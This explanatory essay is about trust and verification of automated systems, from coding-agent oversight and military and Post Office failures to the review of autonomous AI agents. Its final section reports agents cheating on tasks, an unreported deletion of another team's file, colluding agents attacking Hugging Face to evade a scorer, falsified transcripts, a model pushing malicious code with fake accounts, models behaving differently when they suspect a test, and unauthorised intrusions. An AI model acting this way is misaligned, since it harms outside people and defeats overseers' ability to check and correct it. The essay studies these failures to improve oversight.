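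Measures that give people something to compare with the AI's answer have better support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on AI less often if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A doctor who has already written down her own diagnosis will notice if the software disagrees. Explanations of the AI's reasoning can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. For example, if a program solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can see whether the route passes through a wall. An explanation of why a patient may develop diabetes in ten years does not let anyone check the prediction this way, and may only make it more persuasive.

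### Programmers who missed hidden errors

Software should be a favourable case for continued checking, because programmers can run code to see if it works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said he examined a system's work at first, then let it work unchecked once he knew it was doing well. Another hardly looked at what an agent was doing unless something went wrong.

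The researchers then gave 36 other people, mostly programmers of intermediate skill, six short tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit and test it before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed automatic tests, which also displayed a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden error. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

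Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there were results (39 per cent). Their confidence was a poor guide to which errors they had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the errors and beginners 17 per cent, so skill seems to have helped, although these groups had only seven and six members. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants.

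Most of these misses came from people who did some checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required tests.

| What happened | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant did only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
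| The participant's check exposed the error, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the error | 28 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. A prompt to test each kind of transaction in the brief would have helped participants more than a general instruction to check more carefully, which might only have led them to rerun the example.

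After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 28 per cent of hidden errors before this feedback and 51 per cent afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising errors and their checks seemed better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Average confidence hardly changed, even though participants had just seen their own mistakes.

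A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one that had failed its tests, participants fixed 12 of 24 errors. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group had only six people. Overall, participants were no better at fixing hidden errors after a visible failure than before one.

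People who fixed a hidden error spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it. They spent 62 per cent of that time without typing, compared with 43 per cent for the others, probably because they were reading and thinking. An employer who counted clicks or messages to the agent could easily mistake these people for the least active reviewers.

The experiment used small, artificial problems, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort. Programmers who have to maintain the code afterwards might check it more thoroughly. But real programs are often much longer, and programmers at work have no reason to suspect that a researcher has planted an error.

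### Approving and interrupting coding agents

The largest body of evidence from everyday work comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how users supervised the agent. By default at that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could turn on automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

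| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 previous sessions) | More than 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, and half of all turns take less than about 45 seconds. Experienced users let the agent do more without asking permission, but they also stepped in more often. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. On this reading, users monitored the agent more as they trusted it more, unlike in the pasteurisation plant.

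The figures are consistent with that account, but they don't show that people watched more. A new user who dislikes a proposed command can refuse permission, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore come from people interrupting when they would previously have refused permission. To see if people stepped in more often overall, Anthropic would have to count refusals and interruptions together. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

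Many interruptions were not safety checks. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users already had all the help they needed. The rates also compare people at different stages, so those who reached 750 sessions may have supervised differently from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasised that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

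Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives less encouraging figures. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

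The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Complacency after a long run of harmless requests could explain the drop, but so could tiredness. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. Anthropic was announcing an automatic system to replace most manual approvals, which gave it a reason to emphasise how poorly people review. Even so, a real programmer would have to do several times better than these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

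When Claude Code described a plan and asked for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, users can compare a plan with what they asked for without understanding every command.

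## How have organisations balanced trust and checking when they adopted automated systems?

A programmer who misses an error in an AI agent's code often has to deal with the consequences. But in a large organisation, one group may choose an automated system, another may operate it, and a third may suffer when it goes wrong. Whether anyone catches an error then depends partly on who can question the system. In the US Navy, the US Army and the British Post Office, people died or went to prison before anyone fixed the faults.

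### Accurate data and a false report on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and can fire missiles at them with little human help. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, although Aegis had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing.

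Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the events from recordings made aboard the USS Vincennes, which shot down the airliner. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. An operator sent the airliner an electronic request for identification and received a reply in a code that Iranian F-14s used. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still set to the distance of the airfield. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label "F-14".

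As the aircraft came closer, a member of the radar team repeatedly called out that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain as fact, without looking at the console in front of him. He later said of the men who reported it, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain trusted this officer and did not usually read such displays himself. He had moved the officer from another post to sit beside him, and the officer's inexperienced replacement in that post did little to check the radar team's reports.

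The captain of the Vincennes had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Two commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal, and censured the air-defence officer for failing to check it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had decided the outcome, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. He wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle, and the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn. But Crowe also wanted officers to confirm any report that changed their understanding of the situation just before the captain had to decide whether to fire. That standard is realistic, and the check would have taken only a glance on the Vincennes.

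The crew believed each other instead of an accurate machine, so automation bias does not explain this mistake. However, Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so people had to judge that themselves.

It also made the altitude hard to follow. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so crews had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. After the disaster, Crowe suggested that the Navy look into a very similar display. According to a later reconstruction, Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, then reused the old number for an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked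 for the altitude under the old number could have been given the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

The recordings at least meant the truth came out quickly. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor. Within weeks, Fogarty established that it had been climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The faults in the design process received less attention. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA.

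### Aegis after 1988

The military analyst Paul Scharre, cited by Dietterich, reports that the Navy adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations (HROs) on Aegis cruisers after the shootdown. According to notes on Scharre's book *Army of none*, the Navy's submarine safety programme influenced this approach. Aegis crews write and test the rules for what the system may do automatically, but they still trust the automation only when they need it. Under these rules, a crew might let the system identify aircraft in one area but require a person to approve any missile launch.

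Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even though the system could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the identification equipment might be faulty, but told them that if time was short and they could not get the correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Distrusting the equipment would therefore do little to protect an airliner that the crew could not identify.

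It is hard to tell how much safer these changes made Aegis, because its crews rarely have to decide whether to shoot at an unknown aircraft. The changes did not eliminate mistakes. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea, though both of the fighter's crew members survived.

### Patriot crews who learned not to doubt

The Army's Patriot system does a similar job from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the psychologist John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system and traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and it is easier to mistake a friendly aircraft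 for a missile. At first, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

After the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot missile system appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles, the US Army came to rely on its automatic mode, while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. By 2003 crews had a habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", a description that Kahn and colleagues quote.

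Early in the Iraq War, in March 2003, the Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. Commanders then added a further check by putting the launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

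About a week later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so his order allowed the first available launcher to fire. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Sagan had argued that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail, and this safeguard failed because it depended on an officer remembering what mode the system was in.

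Hawley counts these two shootdowns among 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, because it includes an American F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. On either count, friendly fire made up a large share of Patriot's combat incidents.

Few people who knew the system well should have been surprised. There had been reports of close calls in 1991, and pilots disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. Hawley recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team later read his 1992 paper and said it had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account, but the board's finding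 supports it.

An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the second launch. Hawley thought the inquiry had judged the officer in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Army asked his laboratory to study how to keep operators vigilant, but the researchers put much of the blame on decisions designers had made years earlier.

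*Machine Failing* uses this history to argue that HRO research starts too late. Contractors typically wrote military software from a fixed specification and let operators try it only near the end, when changes were expensive. A careful crew then inherits faults it cannot repair. In 1991, for instance, a Patriot system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, partly because of a timing error that grew worse the longer the system ran. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

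This criticism is sound for any inquiry that looks only at crews. The evidence that consulting operators earlier prevents accidents is weaker, because three of the study's four main cases are accidents and the only success is planning software that the Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers moved on before they became experts, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He did not consider Patriot units to be high-reliability organisations.

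Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which favoured the machine's decisions, with the Navy, which favoured human ones, and conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. That conclusion is reasonable, but the Vincennes shootdown is a poor test of the Navy's later approach, because much of what they and Scharre describe dates from after it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches around 2000. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when money appeared to be missing. It prosecuted hundreds of them using Horizon's records as evidence. Kahn and colleagues count 736 wrongful prosecutions, about one a week over 14 years.

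Suppose a customer deposits £1,000 and a fault makes Horizon record the deposit twice. Horizon's total for the till is now £1,000 too high, so when the sub-postmaster counts the cash, it appears to be £1,000 short. An auditor who recounts it will find the same gap, but cannot tell from the count whether somebody took the money or it never existed. To find out, the auditor needs evidence from outside Horizon, such as the customer's receipt or the bank's records.

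The Post Office therefore investigated poor results, often in great detail, but it treated the system's record as correct and judged the person against it. Sub-postmasters could see that something was wrong, but they had little access to the data that might have proved it. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble, so those who rang could not tell that their cases formed a pattern.

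Some branches no doubt lost money through theft or ordinary mistakes, so the Post Office had reason to check its sub-postmasters. But it trusted its Horizon software too much and the sub-postmasters too little, and each error reinforced the other. Anyone sure that the software was right would take each new shortfall as further proof of dishonesty.

The sub-postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one day. A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that the people running the Post Office ought to have realised that the system had faults, but instead "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’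 Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). He was satisfied that some senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*).

That volume mainly covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. In July 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) reported on the rest of the report, which was still to come. The police are waiting for it before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

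The Post Office now accepts much of the criticism. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). A later statement, *We apologise unreservedly*, put compensation at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, an average of over £130,000 each.

### An airline that changed its mind

*In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* describes how three departments of a European airline, which it calls BlueSky, introduced AI. The researchers interviewed 21 employees, read company documents and spent 48 hours observing meetings and demonstrations. In each department, staff automated a task and then brought people back into it when the system disappointed them.

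The customer-relations analysts used AI to group customers for a credit-card campaign. They thought people would only add bias, so they excluded the marketing department. A statistical test indicated 11 groups, but the marketing staff could not understand what they represented. The analysts then asked the marketing staff how many groups they could use, and helped them interpret the groups.

The pricing analysts started out more sceptical and let their system only make recommendations. It kept recommending higher fares on a route where a budget airline was cheaper. When they raised the fares, the planes still filled up. After similar results elsewhere, they let the system set prices on comparable routes with as little human intervention as possible. Then a train accident left people in one region with no way to travel except by air. The system raised fares as demand rose, and the analysts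 stopped it because they didn't want to exploit stranded passengers.

The third department built a tool to forecast how much cargo each flight could carry. When it predicted room for 450 kilograms on one flight, the cargo manager cautiously sent only 350, and even that did not fit. The tool could not account for factors such as how skilfully the ground crew would stack the load. Staff began regularly comparing its forecasts with actual loads and used the differences to improve it.

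From these histories, the researchers concluded that staff automated a task when they had strong trust and little active distrust, and used AI as an assistant when both were strong. Combining the two attitudes would then have a practical benefit. However, the researchers inferred the attitudes from interviews, and in each department distrust rose after an obvious problem, which might by itself have persuaded staff to bring people back, whatever they felt. The one-scale theory also explains equally well why staff trusted the system with one thing, such as calculation, and distrusted it with another, such as fairness.

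The airline is more useful as an example of how an organisation can find faults early. The table compares it with the other three cases.

| Case | Who relied on what | Who could challenge it | What people reviewed | When the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The captain relied on an officer, who relied on a colleague's spoken report | The officer, by looking at his screen | The ship's recordings and the crew's conduct, but little of the design process | Within weeks of the deaths |
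| Patriot | Crews relied on the system's classification of targets | Crews, with about a minute and little training in how to do it | Exercises and tests, which did not lead to an adequate repair | Before the deaths, but the Army acted afterwards |
| Horizon | The Post Office relied on the accounts to accuse branch operators | Operators, who could not see most of the evidence | Individual shortfalls, judged by Horizon's own records | In court, nearly 20 years after the system's introduction |
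| Airline cargo | Staff relied on forecasts of free space | The cargo manager, who could telephone the developers | Forecasts against actual loads | When the cargo did not fit |

Unlike a sub-postmaster, the cargo manager had evidence from the plane, independent of the software, and the developers believed him. Mistakes about cargo are also easy to see and do little harm, so the airline's success does not mean that it would have managed Patriot well.

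### When the people affected have reason to distrust

The pricing system worked as its designers intended when it raised fares after the train accident. Passengers still had good reason to be wary of it, because the airline wanted high fares and they wanted low ones. The analysts protected passengers on that occasion, partly out of concern for the airline's reputation.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that distrust of an AI system can be justified and even desirable. It gives the example of a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' future illnesses and set their premiums. Independent agencies may have certified that the system is accurate, fair and secure. A customer can still reasonably distrust it, even if the insurer never overcharges anyone, because the insurer would profit from overestimating her risk and she cannot see how the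 system reached its estimate. She might also believe that no machine should make such a decision.

An accuracy figure might not reassure her. If the system misjudges 100 customers out of 1,000, it is 90 per cent accurate whether half of those errors raise premiums or nearly all of them do. The insurer has a stronger reason to look for errors that lose it money than for errors that raise premiums.

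Paaßen and colleagues also use Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A sailor who chooses to cross a sea full of pirates takes a risk, while a slave on the same ship is exposed to a danger. Similarly, an insurer that adopts an AI system takes a risk, and its customers face a danger that others have chosen for them. For Luhmann, trust applies only to risks that people choose to take. On this view, asking customers to trust the system makes little sense, though they can reasonably question how the insurer uses it.

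This kind of distrust is directed at how an organisation uses a system, unlike the "healthy distrust" of a user who looks critically at a chatbot's answers. It is also broader than distrust defined as a confident expectation of harm, since Paaßen and colleagues include a mere intuition that something is wrong.

They acknowledge that distrust may delay useful systems, and that a society in which everybody questioned everything could not function. They reply that AI has already been involved in enough discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to justify some delay. A more serious difficulty is that many people lack the knowledge to tell which systems deserve distrust. Others cannot act on their distrust, such as someone who must accept an automated decision to receive welfare payments.

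Including intuitions makes the idea harder to apply, because a justified suspicion and a groundless one can feel the same. Paaßen and colleagues suggest asking what the distrust is based on. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis may be drawing on long experience of the disease. A sub-postmaster who had kept her own paper records would also have had grounds to doubt Horizon. But her distrust, even if healthy, could not have helped her until someone with the power to examine the system took it seriously.

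### Dietterich's three lessons

Dietterich's 2018 paper makes the most direct link between research on high-reliability organisations (HROs) and AI. He argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI must together function as an HRO, because powerful technology magnifies its users' mistakes.

The first recommendation is that engineers should design AI to support the habits of a high-reliability organisation. An AI system should monitor itself, its human team and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models, so that an error in one does less damage. It should also keep track of what it and each team member are good at, so that it can send a problem to the right person. People should be able to understand and predict what it will do.

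The second lesson is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. The third is that AI should monitor the organisation for signs of danger such as overconfidence, complacency and hubris, with the power to halt operations if it finds them.

Dietterich illustrates the second lesson with South Wales Police's use of face recognition. At 15 public events, the force's cameras caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. False alarms therefore made up 91.3 per cent of the 2,685 alarms, which is a share of alarms, not of the people scanned. Most people in a crowd are not wanted by the police, so even a system that rarely misidentifies an innocent person will raise many more false alarms than true ones.

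The police could set the system to raise an alarm only for very close matches, but it would then miss more wanted people. The figures do not show how many it already missed. Like other hidden errors, these would be found only if somebody checked faces that had raised no alarm.

Dietterich thought a careful force could manage this by having a person check every alarm. Each event produced about 179 alarms on average, so at two minutes each the checks would take about six hours, which a small team could handle. But the checks would have to be very good. If the team dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and none of the true ones, officers would still stop about 123 wrong people along with the 234 right ones, so about a third of all stops would be mistakes.

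He contrasted this with a proposal to put face recognition in American police officers' body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to examine a match and no colleague to do it for her, so she could not safely use the same software that police in South Wales could. If the alarms were as unreliable as they were there, more than nine out of ten would be false.

### Can ordinary firms become HROs?

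Dietterich ends by urging that "we only deploy AI technology in organizations that maintain high reliability". He is mainly concerned with high-risk uses, so the rule need not apply to a shop that uses AI to write product descriptions, though taken literally it would exclude most employers. Even for a hospital or a bank, the rule is hard to enforce while researchers have no agreed definition of a high-reliability organisation.

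Becoming a high-reliability organisation (HRO) is also expensive. Few employers could afford as many inspectors and reviewers as Diablo Canyon had. Hawley doubts that people can easily stay wary for long, and notes that several well-known HROs had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organisations. An aircraft carrier's crew also finds out within seconds whether a landing has gone well, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a loan may never find out that the customer would have repaid it, so its staff have much less to learn from.

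A more modest version of Dietterich's rule would be easier to follow. Before deploying a system, an organisation could estimate how many alarms and errors it will produce, and ask whether the people who receive them can deal with them. Patriot's crews would have failed this test in 2003, and so would the Post Office. An ordinary firm can apply the test without becoming an HRO. BlueSky's pricing department, for example, runs regular trials to find out when its analysts do better than the machine, and senior staff teach junior ones to challenge its prices instead of clicking "approve".

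Military writers have shown the most interest in these ideas. *Machine Failing* notes that scholars have proposed HROs as a model for managing autonomous weapons, but considers this model incomplete. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should judge AI by how well it fits into a team of people and machines, not only by how reliable the AI model is. This is close to Dietterich's view that the team is what has to be reliable.

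### Would people accept an AI that watches them?

Dietterich's third lesson is the most likely to meet resistance. In War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, three think-tank fellows, two of them serving officers, similarly recommend that armed forces monitor operators as well as the AI. They point out that aircrews already accept continual evaluation and that some cars use cameras to check that drivers are paying attention, but concede that video may not suit every military task.

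Drivers' behaviour suggests that monitoring alone may not be enough. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature if a driver kept ignoring them. Regulators opened an investigation into that update in April 2024.

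Suspending a feature is a mild form of Dietterich's proposed power to halt operations. People may accept it more readily if it applies to everyone and nobody uses the recordings to punish them, as with observers in airline cockpits. They would probably be less willing to accept a machine's judgement that they had shown hubris.

Such judgements would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a team works 1,000 shifts and becomes dangerously complacent in ten of them. A monitor that detects nine of those ten, and wrongly raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the other shifts, would halt work about 59 times. About 50 of those halts would be unnecessary, and managers would soon be tempted to switch the monitor off.

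A monitor would have an easier job if it compared what people said with the available data, without judging anyone's state of mind. On the Vincennes, it could have alerted the crew that the aircraft was climbing when a sailor called out that it was descending. It is harder to say whether the monitor should also have had the power to stop the missile launch, because while stopping work on a flight deck is usually safe, a warship that holds its fire may be sunk if the attack is real.

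## Does "trust but verify" work for AI agents that act on their own?

Dietterich proposed that AI should watch over its users. In 2026 it was more urgent to watch over AI agents, which do a job through a long series of their own actions, such as running programs, visiting websites and sending messages. Few employers have time to approve every action, so the natural way to apply "trust but verify" is to let agents work and then check a sample of their actions.

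Review by sampling assumes that a result shows how the system reached it, that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone checks, and that checks come soon enough to matter. These assumptions hold when an inspector weighs one in every hundred bottles filled by a machine. If a bottle is filled correctly, the machine almost certainly did nothing wrong along the way. It fills the bottles she weighs in the same way as the others, and the lorry doesn't leave until she has finished. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on all three assumptions for AI agents.

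### A good result can hide a forbidden route

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One of them, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

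In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A manager who checked only the free space would have found nothing wrong.

Cheating rates varied almost eightyfold, from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent. Most office tasks probably offer less opportunity to cheat than these scenarios, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will cheat at work.

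The attack on Hugging Face in July began during a test in which the scorer checked only results. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In the test, each agent had to retrieve a piece of data to prove that it had broken into a target program through a particular weakness. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it.

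OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so these answers would have passed. But the agents had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to examine the record of their actions. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Call-centre staff in Nagin's study cheated less when they expected a check, whereas these agents tried to defeat the one they expected.

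An agent may also reach a correct answer by using information it shouldn't have. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents that solved test problems with information they would not have had in the real situation, so their correct answers gave a false idea of what they could do.

Reviewers therefore need a record of each agent's actions, called a transcript, as well as its results. Transcripts usually include the reasoning the model writes as it works. In the Hugging Face case, investigators learned from this reasoning why agents had joined the attack, because many had discussed their cheating openly.

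Transcripts are not always accurate, however. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. All the falsifications it saw were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more elaborate ones that were harder to spot. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Reviewers would find it much harder to check agents that were trying to deceive them.

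### Behaviour during a test may not match behaviour at work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had an incident in July while testing agents' hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

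The institute then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the others held back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
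|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

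An AI agent could misbehave much more often in real work than in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of cases, but only when it does not suspect it is being tested. If it suspects this in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real jobs, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent, while the true rate at work is 18 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make testers more confident in the 2 per cent figure without bringing it closer to the true rate.

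Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, because it believes nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its rate of 32 per cent may be too high.

Even the two zeros in the table have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier or it were more skilled. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be wrong or outside its task. That is more reassuring, but it may have judged this way because it suspected it was being tested.

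The institute also replayed the July incident in simulation, starting just before the attack. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run they observed, but when they stopped it and asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though the instruction was in a summary of its earlier work, where an agent would not normally find instructions. Five other models also often attacked after similar additions, despite giving the right answer when asked. An employer who asks an agent whether it would break a rule may therefore get an answer that sounds truthful but is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

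One remedy is to sample an agent's real work after it has finished. A reviewer who picks last week's transcripts at random gives no warning, just as inspectors under the INF Treaty named the site they wanted to see only after they had landed. Sampling afterwards does not help if an agent mistakes a real job for an exercise and does real damage while working. Some models write that they are in a simulation even during ordinary use, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, and Mythos 5 described its real target as a "persona". The researchers therefore recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model had worked out that it was in one.

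### Checks that come too late, or too early

Sampling finished work is only useful if somebody can still correct the mistakes. A manager who finds a mistake in a draft report can fix it before the client reads it, but she can't do much about a file that an agent has deleted unless there is a copy.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI search the company used to find relevant transcripts quickly had missed some. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missing transcripts contained a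 fourth incident, from January.

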